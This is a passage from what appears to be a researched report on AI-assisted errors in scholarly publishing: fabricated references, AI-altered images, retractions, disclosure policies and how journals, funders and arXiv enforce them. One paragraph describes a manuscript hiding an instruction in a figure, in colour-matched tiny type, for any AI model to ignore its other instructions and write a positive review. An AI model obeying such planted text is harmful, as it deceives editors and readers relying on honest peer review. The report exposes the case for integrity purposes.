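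In the *PNAS* case, Copilot garbled a list of papers that the authors had chosen, whereas this author used AI both to find sources and to interpret them. Looking up the titles would have exposed the invented references, but only reading the real ones would have shown whether the AI described them accurately.

The journal learned of the possible manipulation while it was investigating the references. The publisher, BMJ Group, declined to tell Retraction Watch what had happened, and the notice doesn't identify who was responsible. The author agreed to the retraction. Because so little is known, the case provides almost no evidence about how well honest reviewers check references. The earlier comparison of preprints with their published versions is much better evidence.

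A different kind of manipulation works only if a reviewer uploads the manuscript to a chatbot and relies on its answer. Nick Brown, who searches published research for problems, found a hidden instruction in a preprint for any AI model reading it to ignore its other instructions and write a good review. The instruction was in a figure, in tiny type that exactly matched the colour of the graph. The paper later appeared in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, whose publisher has since retracted it, according to Retraction Watch. An author who hides such an instruction is betting that the reviewer won't check the paper either.

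### Pictures, measurements and proofs

Faulty images can lead to fast retractions. In February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review of sperm stem cells illustrated with the image generator Midjourney. One figure showed a rat with impossibly large genitals and labels that weren't words. Readers ridiculed it online, and the journal retracted the article within three days.

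"Cellular functions of spermatogonial stem cells in relation to JAK/STAT signaling pathway," which Frontiers retracted in 2024, became a symbol of careless use of AI because of its generated image of a rat. Two safeguards had worked before publication. The paper disclosed that its figures were made with Midjourney, and one of the reviewers raised concerns about them. Frontiers said that the authors hadn't responded to those concerns, but the editors published the article anyway.

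The *New England Journal of Medicine* published a photograph of black casts from the airways of an 87-year-old man who had been in a forest fire, with a tape measure along the top to show their size. A commenter on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, pointed out that the tape started at an odd place and its numbers were out of order. The authors then acknowledged that they had used an AI tool to move the tape measure. They wrote in the retraction notice that they hadn't known the journal's policy on altering images.

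One author told Retraction Watch (*NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery*, 2026) that the patient was critically ill and the team had placed the ruler crookedly in a hurry. He said they wanted the picture to be "neater and more readable" and had changed nothing clinical. They sent the journal the original images. If his account is right, the diagnosis stands. One reader of the site thought a correction with the original photograph would have been fairer. But the ruler was the only measurement in the picture, and because a tool redrew it, readers can't tell from the published image whether the scale is right. The scrambled numbers also show that the team hadn't looked closely at the tool's output. According to 李 and 梅, the journal has software for verifying citations, but it would not have helped here.

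The clearest recent example of a failure in the reasoning itself comes from a company, not a university. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems in mathematics and computer science. Less than 24 hours later it withdrew three because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A proof checker would have rejected a faulty step before release. The three are about 0.4% of the total, which is a low rate, but one day gave readers little time to work through several hundred proofs. No journal was involved, so these were preprint withdrawals, not formal retractions.

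Retractions of AI-assisted papers for bad analysis are harder to find, probably because such errors are hard to see. Anyone can search for a cited title or notice an absurd figure, but readers seldom have the code and logs that would expose a bad analysis. The retraction record therefore leans towards errors that are easy to check, and the scarcity of retractions for bad analysis isn't evidence that the analyses are sound.

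### Who notices, and how long it takes

Outsiders found many of these problems. A reader spotted the fabricated references in a paper on whistleblowing, which another ethics journal retracted in 2025. *Research Progress and Clinical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Tang and Zhao, 2025) reviewed the uses of generative AI in caring for older pregnant women. Someone outside the journal questioned the accuracy of one reference, the publisher investigated, and the journal retracted the review that December.

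A colleague at a hospital in Sheffield asked the librarian Jessica Waite for help with two recent articles cited in a paper on bowel surgery. She checked the journal issues where they should have been and found different articles. Twelve of the paper's 14 references turned out not to exist. Waite caught the problem because a colleague wanted to read the sources, not through an audit, and most references are never read.

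Scholars also learn of false citations when they are named as the authors. In March 2026, the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to six scholars to tell them that the journal had retracted an article that falsely cited them. One of them, Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, told Retraction Watch (*Above and beyond*, 2026) that she suspects most such citations are never discovered. The audits of reference lists support her suspicion.

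The cases also suggest that journals deal with more visible errors faster. The rat and the ruler took days, and the OpenAI preprints, which mathematicians all over the world were looking at, took hours. The four papers with false references took between two and nine months. The quickest was the Hong Kong study, whose senior author had asked for the retraction. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Retraction Watch is more likely to report striking cases.

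In *Dissecting AI-related Paper Retraction Across Countries and Institutions*, Saqr (2026) analysed 3,974 retracted papers from the Retraction Watch Database. The median time from publication to retraction was 672 days, or about 22 months, and a quarter of the papers took more than 1,246 days. For retractions linked to computer-generated text, Saqr reports a median of about 600 days, compared with more than 1,300 days in the United States and Japan, where problems with data and images are more common.

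The 600-day figure needs care because it describes the institutions where such retractions cluster, and one of Saqr's two example universities, Sichuan Normal, has a median of 1,238 days in the study's own table. Timing would also affect any such comparison. Nobody could publish a paper written with ChatGPT before the end of 2022, so by late 2025 the longest possible delay was about three years. Image fraud has had decades to produce slow cases. At one Japanese institute the median delay was 4,054 days, about 11 years, which a paper written with a chatbot can't reach until the 2030s. The slowest AI cases are still to come, so the typical delay will probably exceed 600 days.

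### The papers that stay uncorrected

Topaz's team audited biomedical papers and found 2,810 with at least one fabricated reference. Journals had corrected or retracted about 45 of these, leaving 98.4% without a correction or retraction notice.

Some of the remaining 2,765 papers may still get a notice. Fabricated references became much more common in 2025, so many of the flagged papers were less than a year old when the audit ended in February 2026. If a typical retraction comes 22 months after publication, a paper from July 2025 would reach that point in about May 2027. But that figure covers only papers that journals do retract, and most faulty papers may never be retracted.

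Public complaints don't always speed up corrections either. In November 2025 *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published an article criticising PubPeer as open to misuse. PubPeer users soon pointed out that five of its references didn't appear to exist and that three more had wrong links. One credited a co-founder of Retraction Watch with a *Nature* article he hadn't written. A year later the journal hadn't updated the article, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026). Springer Nature also publishes the journal that retracted the Hong Kong study in two months, but the two journals have different editors, and in the Hong Kong case the author wanted the paper withdrawn.

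In the earlier laboratory example, the expected penalty for not looking up references was only 0.16% of a paper because journals had acted on only 1.6% of the papers with false references. If late notices eventually raise that share to 10%, the expected penalty becomes 1% of a paper. That would have justified an hour of checking before AI, when the threshold was about 0.5%, but it is below the later threshold of about 2%. Journals would have to act on about a fifth of these papers to make an hour of checking worthwhile again.

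This assumes that the author loses only the paper. The Hong Kong professor also lost an administrative post, and an author who thinks such a loss is likely has a much stronger reason to check. But when penalties are rare, even if severe, the careless labs that escape them can do best of all, as they did in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

People disagree about the right penalty. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two American medical journals, argued in a commentary on the audit that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, because authors are responsible for everything in it. 李 and 梅 report that Bauchner also regards fabricated references as misconduct. Topaz and colleagues asked for a milder response, prompt correction or retraction when the false references affect a paper's conclusions. Another person who spoke to Retraction Watch pointed out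 that research misconduct is defined to include intent, and that institutions, not journals, decide whether it happened.

The strict rule is simple to apply because editors don't have to guess an author's intent. It would treat the *PNAS* paper, which mangled the details of papers its authors had apparently chosen themselves, the same as a paper whose whole literature review was written by a chatbot. It could also discourage authors from reporting their own errors. An author who finds a false reference in their published paper can now ask for a correction and lose little. If retraction were automatic, many would keep quiet, and fewer errors would come to light because journals rarely find them themselves. However, hardly any authors seem to volunteer corrections now, so the rule may not deter many.

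### Counting retractions

Retraction Watch's database had more than 63,000 retracted articles by February 2026, according to the Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH, 2026). Journals retracted a record of more than 10,000 articles in 2023. Much of that total came from the publisher Hindawi, which retracted papers in bulk after finding organised manipulation of peer review.

The database labels each retraction with one or more reasons, including computer-aided or computer-generated content. *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026* (Sokolov, 2026) found that 23.6% of the retractions in 2025 had this label. None of them were from Hindawi, so the problem continued after that publisher's clean-up. In a year with 5,000 retractions, that share would be about 1,200 papers.

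This is the best available figure for retractions linked to AI, but the label is an imperfect measure of them. According to Retraction Watch, it covers any content from a text generator or a randomising algorithm, and its examples include SCIgen and Mathgen, programs that were producing nonsense papers in computer science and mathematics long before ChatGPT. The label can also miss cases, because fabricated references come under a separate label for problems with referencing. A paper whose notice mentions false references but not AI may never get the computer label, and the higher education editorial could easily be one such paper.

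Retraction notices sometimes give the wrong cause too. A Sage journal recently corrected its retraction notice for a 2022 article on heart disease that used "cardiovascular breakdown" for heart failure and "attractive resonance" for magnetic resonance. Such phrases come from software that swaps words for synonyms to fool plagiarism detectors. The mistake seems to have happened because someone overlooked that this practice is older than language models.

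*Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), by staff at the publisher MDPI, classifies each 2025 retraction in the same database only by its most serious reason.

| Main reason, 2025 | Share of retractions |
|---|---|
| Compromised peer review or paper mills | 43% |
| Manipulated citations | 23% |
| Manipulated images or data | 15% |
| Everything else | 19% |

AI isn't among the top three reasons, although nearly a quarter of the retractions had the computer label. Both can be true because a single paper often has several faults. A paper mill may use a chatbot to write a manuscript, pad it with irrelevant citations and then arrange friendly reviewers, and MDPI would count that paper under peer review. This suggests that many of the retractions with the computer label involve fraud rather than a researcher who ran out of time to check. Saqr found the same overlap in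 China and India, where labels for computer-generated content often occur together with signs of paper mills. The six cases above are more relevant than the 23.6% to whether ordinary researchers check less.

MDPI's staff warn that their categories depend partly on the judgement of whoever does the sorting. They add that retraction notices are hard to use as data because publishers, worried about lawsuits and reputations, often write them cautiously, which can make them vague or ambiguous.

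A rise in retractions does not necessarily mean that research is getting worse, since better detection also leads to more retractions. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, told The Scientist (2026) that he thinks the increase is a good thing because it means people are cleaning up the record.

### Whether pressure was to blame

Saqr concludes that fraudulent use of AI is concentrated in countries where researchers face the most extreme pressure to publish, but the data don't establish this. The study doesn't measure pressure, and its retraction scores aren't adjusted for the number of papers each country publishes. China's score is the highest, nearly four times India's, but China also publishes more papers than any other country. Saqr also suspects that detection methods are biased because they pick up clumsy phrasing and miss fluent English, which would hide some American and British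 cases.

The individual cases also don't show whether funding competition contributed to the retractions. The authors who gave explanations described what they had done with AI, such as formatting a list or straightening a ruler. The doctor who mentioned being in a hurry was referring to a hospital emergency, not a grant deadline. The university's reported statements about the doctoral student in Hong Kong don't include a motive, so a need for publications is only a guess.

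The authors who skipped these checks were in very different positions. They included a professor, a doctoral student, the editors of an academic journal, and a school pupil, who doesn't compete for grants. So the lapse can happen without competition for funding. Competition could still make it more common, but six cases that reached the news can't show whether it does.

Better retraction notices would help show whether competition for funding contributes to these retractions. Topaz and colleagues want research integrity databases to record fabricated references as a separate category, which would let researchers distinguish them from older kinds of citation fraud. If notices also stated what the author had used AI for and who had found the problem, researchers could match the retracted papers with similar ones from the same journals, as Fanelli and colleagues did for retractions in 2010 and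 2011. They could then check whether the authors were between contracts or had just lost a grant.

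## What journals and funders require, and how it is enforced

Journals rarely retract papers for unchecked AI output, so authors' reasons to check depend largely on journals' and funders' other rules and on whether anyone enforces them. Journals and funders may ask authors to take responsibility for accuracy, disclose AI use, avoid certain uses, or provide evidence of checking. Almost all ask authors to take responsibility, and most journals also ask for disclosure. Very few ask for evidence of checking, although it is the only one of the four that would let an editor see whether anyone had checked.

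### Journals and publishers

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under its *Use of AI by Authors*, authors who use AI should explain how in both the cover letter and the paper, and should review and edit the output carefully because it can be wrong, incomplete or biased. Hiding AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances, but skipping the review carries no matching penalty. Journals can still correct or retract a paper that turns out to be wrong, as they could before the AI rule.

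ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* says editors and reviewers shouldn't upload a manuscript to an AI system that can't guarantee confidentiality unless the authors have given explicit permission. This protects unpublished work but makes automated checking harder, because a reviewer can't paste a suspicious paper into just any chatbot.

Zhang's *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (2026) reports that Elsevier, one of the largest academic publishers, updated its rules this summer. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* covers AI agents and "deep research" tools as well as chatbots. According to the policy's Japanese version, authors may use these tools but must check the output for accuracy, completeness and fairness, including the references, which a tool may have invented. The duty to verify is clear, but Elsevier does not see authors do the checking.

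Journals' rules on which uses of AI are acceptable differ a good deal. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 96 of 97 neurology journals with AI rules require disclosure, and *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* found that 79 of 84 endocrinology journals do. But 79% of the neurology journals let authors generate content with AI, compared with 26% of the endocrinology journals, and 45% of the endocrinology journals forbid it. An author who resubmits a paper from a neurology journal to an endocrinology journal may therefore find that the same use of AI is now forbidden, even if the paper has been checked just as carefully.

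The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, revised its retraction guidelines in 2025. Journals should now retract papers for any form of misrepresentation, and COPE's examples include "undisclosed involvement" of AI, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Read literally, this lets a journal retract a correct paper because its author hid that a chatbot had polished the English, while an author who disclosed the chatbot but checked nothing would not risk retraction until someone found an error. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, said the main reason for the revision was systematic problems such as paper mills, so COPE was probably more concerned with fraud than with light editing.

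The guidelines set no deadline for retractions because investigations vary in length. Andrew Grey, a researcher in Auckland whose complaints have led to many retractions, called this too vague and wanted journals to publish a notice within a few weeks of deciding to retract. When an investigation will take several months, COPE does recommend attaching a public warning to the paper, called an expression of concern.

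### What a disclosure can show

Disclosing the use of an AI tool doesn't show whether the author checked its output. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, argues that responsible authors need "authorial warrant", the ability to understand, justify and defend each claim in their part of a paper. A good test is whether they can reconstruct the reasoning behind a claim without relying on the model's answer, though they don't have to be able to produce the result from scratch.

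The same use of a tool can pass or fail this test. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot for papers on a topic, reads each one, and searches a database for others. Mirończuk calls this routine delegation. If the researcher instead relies on the chatbot's list to determine which studies count as the evidence, the tool has shaped the argument, and the researcher needs to have evaluated its choices. In either case, the researcher could truthfully write that they used AI to suggest references.

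Mirończuk wants training and supervision to build this ability, and deliberately proposes no new reporting requirement. That seems sensible for honest researchers, but it gives editors nothing to enforce. The *Frontiers* review with the AI-drawn rat disclosed its image generator, but the journal still published the figure with nonsense labels.

### Funders

NIH has one of the strictest rules on AI in grant applications. Starting with the 25 September 2025 deadline, NIH (2025) does not consider applications the applicants' original ideas if AI "substantially developed" them or any section of them. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it can refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct investigations in US health research. It can also disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant. NIH introduced the rule after some investigators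 submitted more than 40 applications in a single round with the help of AI, and the same notice limits how many each person can submit.

This rule protects originality but does little for verification. It prohibits a research plan drafted by a model even if the applicant spent a week checking every sentence, but allows a careless plan written by hand. The notice also doesn't define "substantially", though NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) allows AI in limited aspects of an application to reduce administrative work. It is therefore unclear whether the rule would prohibit the funded abstracts that Qian and colleagues found to be 10% to 15% AI-modified. The marker words that Naser counted kept rising in NIH abstracts until mid-2026, but researchers had probably written most of those applications before the rule began, so the trend doesn't yet show the rule's effect.

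A later reminder to researchers from NIH and ORI staff addresses verification more directly. The staff listed situations that they may consider misconduct, including presenting non-existent, AI-generated references "overtly as real", which could count as fabricating data. They also advised researchers to confirm that their references are accurate and to describe their use of AI in enough detail for others to reproduce the work.

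ORI can find misconduct only if the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so many cases would depend on whether failing to check is reckless. ORI's 2024 regulation defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk. Chatbots are well known to invent references, so an investigator could reasonably call it reckless to submit a chatbot's reference list without opening any of the references. The *PNAS* commentary would be easier to defend, since its two authors gave Copilot genuine ID numbers and expected it only to format them. NIH gives no count of such cases and says only that it has occasionally observed problems.

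The US National Science Foundation (NSF) defines misconduct to include fabrication, falsification and plagiarism that a person commits using an AI tool, according to the same reminder. Researchers therefore can't escape responsibility by blaming the software, but the definition doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

Other funders have mostly held applicants responsible for their work and asked them to disclose AI use. In December 2023, NSF encouraged applicants to state whether and how they had used generative AI, and the European Research Council's governing body said that applicants who use AI remain fully responsible for their text. The European Commission's non-binding "living guidelines", first published in March 2024, recommend that researchers report the AI tools they used substantially. UKRI's 2024 policy bars assessors from using generative AI to judge applications. China's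 science ministry, which oversees the National Natural Science Foundation of China, was stricter with applicants, telling researchers in December 2023 not to have generative AI write application materials directly. These policies first appeared before AI agents could run a whole analysis, and they are mainly about writing.

### Rules that ask for evidence

A few journals ask for more than a statement. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of the Philippine ear, nose and throat surgery journal PJOHNS, requires authors who generate research results with AI to supply the full prompt, the time and date, and the tool's version. Another journal's policy, reproduced in *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading*, lets editors ask for an author's prompts and outputs and reject or retract the paper if the author can't provide them.

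Prompts and outputs would help an editor in some of the cases above. The editor could compare the references a chatbot supplied with those in the manuscript, or see that the author had asked for a "compelling" finding. But prompts and outputs don't show whether the author checked the work, because an author who never read the output can submit it as easily as one who checked every line. Evidence of checking would be something like a log of a colleague rerunning the code, or the passage in each cited paper that supports the claim.

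In 2026, the AI conference NeurIPS had a policy limiting AI use in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, and used software from the detection company Pangram to check whether authors were following it. NeurIPS (2026) decided to reject 178 submissions (18.4%) without review and to ask for evidence of "substantial human engagement" for another 123 (12.7%). This is serious enforcement, but the organisers were checking whether people had written the papers, so an author could presumably satisfy them with dated drafts full of mistakes.

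Sharing data and code lets readers check results. Phelan (2026), in *First Editorial of 2026*, reports that *Science* has worked with the company DataSeer to see whether its authors follow its rule on sharing both. *Back to Basics* (2026), a post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, proposes that journals ask for detailed disclosure only when AI was used on the data, statistics or code, because those uses affect whether others can reproduce the result. For language editing, it recommends a routine, neutral declaration. This would let editors focus on the uses where checking matters, though it would miss a false reference that a chatbot added while polishing a paragraph, as happened to Topaz.

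### Sanctions for false references

Enforcement is firmest where an editor can prove a fault without proving that anyone used AI. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language processing, rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference because they cited non-existent works. According to ACL, the organisers waited until the papers were final and no longer anonymous, ran an automated check, and had senior members confirm each flagged reference by hand. They also noted that the references broke the rules regardless of who or what had written them, so they did not have to prove AI use.

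Losing an accepted paper is a heavy penalty for an author, who may already have listed it on a CV or in a grant application. The *Journal of Science Communication* goes further in principle and will reject, withdraw or retract any manuscript found to have fabricated references, before or after publication.

After GPTZero found fabricated references in more than 50 papers from NeurIPS 2025, computer scientists argued over whether the conference should retract the papers or allow corrections. In a statistics blog post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) asks what a single invented reference reveals about the rest of a paper, and her sarcastic title shows her disapproval of the conference board's milder view. According to Fortune, academic norms have in principle long allowed an editor to reject a paper for even one fabricated citation. The fair response probably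 depends on the reference. An invented study that supports the main claim is far more damaging than one in a list of six background papers, but rejecting a paper for any fabricated citation saves editors the time needed to tell the two apart.

arXiv punishes the author as well as the paper. Since May 2026, when Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reported the change, authors have risked a one-year suspension if a paper contains clear signs of unchecked AI output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced it in a thread on X and explained it to *Nature*, but there was no formal page on arXiv's own site, according to Tay. Examples include false references, a chatbot's comments left in the text, and placeholder numbers that the author never replaced with real results.

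In an interview with CERN Courier (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said the threshold for suspension is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". An algorithm flags suspect papers, and readers can report others. Suspended authors can ask to return after a year. In a number of cases, arXiv will then accept only their peer-reviewed work, typically until they have submitted three such papers. Dietterich's original version applied this condition to every later submission. Sigurðsson describes the suspension as a way to enforce existing rules, not as a new rule.

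Co-authors are usually jointly responsible for a paper, which gives them a reason to look at parts they would otherwise leave to a colleague. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would instead let the group identify and punish whoever posted the paper, though arXiv may also suspend that person. People listed as authors without being asked are exempt.

A suspension also affects the laboratory in the example differently from a retraction, because the laboratory loses time. Suppose a preprint is worth a tenth of a paper to its author, and looking up the references takes an hour per paper. Before AI, the laboratory posts about 5 papers a year, so it would lose the equivalent of 0.5 papers in a year's suspension, and looking up the references is worthwhile if more than about 1% of unchecked papers lead to a suspension. With AI, it posts about 20 papers a year and would lose the equivalent of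 2, and the break-even rate is still about 1%. The larger loss cancels the extra temptation to skip checking that faster writing creates. If one unchecked paper in ten has a false reference, arXiv would have to catch only about a tenth of those papers to make checking worthwhile. The value of a preprint is a guess, and a laboratory in a field that rarely uses arXiv would lose much less.

The list of examples shows how limited the rule is. An author who runs a reference checker and deletes stray chatbot comments is safe, even if nobody has rerun the analysis. Sigurðsson says the tools arXiv uses also go out of date quickly, because AI systems improve and users adapt to its measures.

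### How many authors disclose

The best-known figure on compliance comes from *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), which *PNAS* published in 2026. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of that period to 0.43% two years later.

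They also estimated that in early 2025 the share of text modified by AI was about 40 times the share of papers that disclosed using it. Because this ratio compares a share of text with a share of papers, it does not mean that one in 40 papers that used AI disclosed it, as the study and Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) present it. A ratio of 40 implies that about 17% of the text was AI-modified. If a typical user had AI rewrite half of a paper, about 34% of papers used AI, and only one in 80 of those disclosed it.

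The disclosure rate He and Bu report may also be too low, because they counted statements in the methods and acknowledgements sections. Many journals ask for the statement in a separate section just before the references, which their count may have missed.

Other studies find higher rates. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* covers one field, and *Lexical Diffusion* covers a single journal, *Ophthalmology Science*. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a blog post by Awesome Capital, summarises two research letters on manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network and BMJ journals. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examines two AI conferences, ICLR and EMNLP, the latter of which specialises in language processing.

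| Papers | Number | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Journals in many fields, since 2023 | 75,172 | 0.1% |
| Medical education journals | 2,046 | 2.5% |
| *Ophthalmology Science* | 633 | 4.4% |
| Submissions to JAMA Network and BMJ journals | Not given | 3.3% to 5.7% |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 3,216 | 40% |
| Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 64% |

AI researchers may use these tools more than doctors do, and may feel less embarrassed about it. But the conferences also asked about AI use more directly. EMNLP's submission checklist had a place to disclose it. ICLR encouraged a separate section about it in the paper and said it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, but disclosure rates clearly needn't stay near zero.

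The statements contain little about checking. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, of whom 71% expected authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work and 62% expected a description of human oversight. Authors accepted responsibility in only 2% of the EMNLP statements and 23% of the ICLR ones. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the text, which respondents thought rarely needed disclosing. Generating synthetic data, the use respondents most wanted to know about, appeared in 2.1%, though fewer authors may use AI this way.

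The same AI-use disclosure appeared in 95 ICLR submissions. Its wording followed good practice, listing what the AI had and hadn't done and stating that the authors took full responsibility. The papers did not share authors, although Mohapatra and Pruthi first suspected they did. An AI detector classified the statement as machine-written. Presumably many authors asked a chatbot for a disclosure and received the same text.

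They suggest a standard template in which authors describe how they reviewed AI-assisted work, for example by stating that two authors tested the code. This would at least make authors claim a specific check, and a claim that two named people tested the code is easier to disprove than "we take full responsibility". The 95 copies show the template's weakness, which is that a chatbot can fill it in too.

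### Whether journal policies change what authors do

He and Bu also compared journals with and without AI policies. They classified 5,114 journals in January 2025, found that about 70% had a policy, and estimated the share of AI text in 5.2 million papers from 2021 to mid-2025. The share grew at the same rate in both groups. Three other detection methods and an analysis of full texts instead of abstracts gave similar results.

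The growth comparison is good evidence that having a policy doesn't slow the spread of AI writing, but very few of the policies try to. Of the journals with a policy, 3,556 require disclosure and 27 ban AI. A journal that permits AI and requires disclosure has no reason to expect less AI text, so the comparison doesn't test whether its rule works. A better test would measure disclosure, but there is little evidence on that. About two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, and roughly two-thirds of journals have one. If those journals also published about two-thirds of all papers, authors were no more likely to disclose when the journal had a policy.

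The comparison has other limits, most of which He and Bu acknowledge. They didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so some rules may have been only weeks old. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. Most of these had no policy in January, so the two groups were never very different. The method also can't distinguish text that a model polished from text that it wrote from scratch.

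Rules can also become outdated. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had disclosure rules, and that 29 of those closely followed the rules of four professional societies. The societies had each changed their rules between one and four times since early 2023, mostly in minor ways, while AI tools advanced from chatbots that edited paragraphs to agents that run experiments. None of the societies specified which details a disclosure statement should include.

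### Editors who don't enforce the rules

Disclosure rules depend on editors to enforce them, and some editors are unwilling to. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Munger (2026), a political scientist and journal editor, writes that in two months three reputable journals asked him to review papers he thought were substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, but these authors had either disclosed nothing or left out much of what they had done. Munger wrote to the editors each time. None would do more than invite him to raise the issue in his review, and some told him that their publishers had ruled out formal enforcement.

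Three cases from one reviewer, who identified the AI text by his own judgement, can't show how common this is. But the editors' reported reason matters because it isn't a lack of proof. A publisher may reasonably fear lawsuits or making false accusations, but it may also fear losing fees. In Open Library of Humanities' *AI Policy Editorial Consultation Report* (2026), editors complained that AI-written submissions were becoming impossible to detect. One objected to punishing reviewers merely suspected of using AI, and the same objection applies to authors.

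Munger thinks unenforced rules are worse than unclear ones, because when rules aren't enforced, competition rewards whoever ignores them. He proposes that editors immediately reject badly written papers and give the writing as the reason, without mentioning AI. Editors already have that power, and he estimates that sending a paper out for review takes them about 20 times as long as rejecting it. In the special issue he is editing, authors may use AI at every stage, but they must verify the output and the writing must be good.

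Quickly rejecting papers for bad prose would save scarce reviewer time. It would do less for accuracy, because a newer model or a better prompt can fix the prose without fixing a wrong analysis. It could also hurt authors who write awkwardly in their second language, some of whom now use AI to avoid that. An editor who asked to see the code would learn more about whether anyone had checked the paper, but that takes longer.

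### Whether disclosure penalises honest authors

Critics of disclosure rules argue that the rules mainly hurt the authors who follow them. Authors will learn to hide their AI use if disclosing it is risky and hiding it isn't. *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, a preprint that compares publishers' policies, found that only Wiley states that disclosed AI use is not a ground for rejection, and that none offers a special appeal for authors who think a reviewer held the disclosure against them.

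Even a small risk of punishment could be enough to make disclosing AI use the better choice. Suppose a paper has a 40% chance of acceptance, and disclosing AI use lowers it to 38% because some reviewers disapprove. If the journal proves undisclosed use, it rejects the paper. Hiding AI use then gives the paper a better chance of acceptance unless editors catch and punish it at least 5% of the time. In Munger's three cases, they punished nobody.

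It is less certain that disclosure lowers a paper's chances. In an experiment that Mirończuk describes, 402 Americans without research training judged it less acceptable for a scientist to delegate work to a language model than to a PhD student, and expected less accurate results. They weren't told whether the scientist had checked the output, and reviewers might react differently. But in a 2026 experiment that Mohapatra and Pruthi cite, disclosure made readers trust an abstract more, because without it they speculated about where the text came from. Those readers rated abstracts clearest when a person had written them and a model had edited them. The penalty seems to depend on what the author discloses. Someone who used AI for grammar may have little to fear, while someone who used it to design the study has more reason not to disclose it.

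Authors have other reasons not to disclose AI use. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many journals require disclosure when AI edits a text but not when it checks grammar, and authors can't easily tell the two apart. Authors who disclose that they used AI to translate also reveal that English probably isn't their first language. In *Ophthalmology Science*, authors who disclosed AI use were less likely to work in English-speaking countries, so any bias against disclosure would fall more heavily on researchers elsewhere. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding language-related disclosures from reviewers until they have made their decision.

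Alex Glynn, who studies research literacy at the University of Louisville, does not accept fear of stigma as a reason to hide AI use. He compares hiding it to hiding a conflict of interest and told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, that he would describe it "as a lie". He wants journals to drop exemptions for light editing, because nobody can say where light editing stops, and to retract papers more quickly when misuse is clear. A rule without exemptions is easier to understand, but almost every author would have to disclose something, so readers could not use the disclosures to pick out the papers that need a closer look.

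The best argument for disclosure rules is that they make later sanctions possible. Most journals allow AI use, but a false statement about it is misrepresentation, and an editor can act on that without judging whether the science is sound. An honest disclosure can also protect an author whom a detector wrongly accuses, because it predates the dispute. However, conferences and arXiv can penalize false references without a disclosure.

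Authors can less easily excuse failing to disclose AI use as an oversight when they have to answer a question about it. Since October 2026 the medical publisher JMIR has asked authors a dedicated question about AI at submission and resubmission, and it publishes the answer. An author who used AI must admit it or give a false answer. If a journal also promised, as Wiley does, not to reject papers for disclosed AI use, authors would risk less by being honest and more by lying. Editors would still need proof that an answer was false, and publishers would have to let them act on it.

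## Caps, lotteries and other changes to the competition

Rules on accuracy and disclosure set standards for authors but leave them the same reasons to produce as much as possible. Funders, journals and arXiv can also change how much authors gain from producing more. They can limit how much each person submits, award some of the money by chance, judge applicants on something other than a written proposal, or pay people to check work. All of these ideas have supporters, but there are few measurements of their effects.

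### Limits on grant applications

Since the September 2025 deadline, NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from any principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. The limit includes renewals, revisions, second attempts at a failed proposal and proposals with several joint leaders, but not training and conference grants. If AI can draft a proposal in an afternoon, a researcher has little reason to hold back a weak one, but under the limit it would use up one of six chances.

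The total number of applications has kept growing anyway. NIH reviewed a record 33,640 applications for its May 2026 funding round, according to its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). By September it had received more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round, and the deadlines for small-business grants had not yet passed.

This doesn't prove that the limit failed, because few people ever came near it. NIH described the share of investigators who submit more than six applications a year as relatively low. Suppose that 2 investigators in 100 submit ten applications each and the other 98 average one and a half. A limit of six cuts the total from 167 to 159, or about 5%, and modest growth in applications that year would hide the drop. The number of NIH awards also fell in both 2025 and 2026, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years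 of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). More researchers therefore had a failed proposal to rework, and a limit of six a year leaves plenty of room to submit again.

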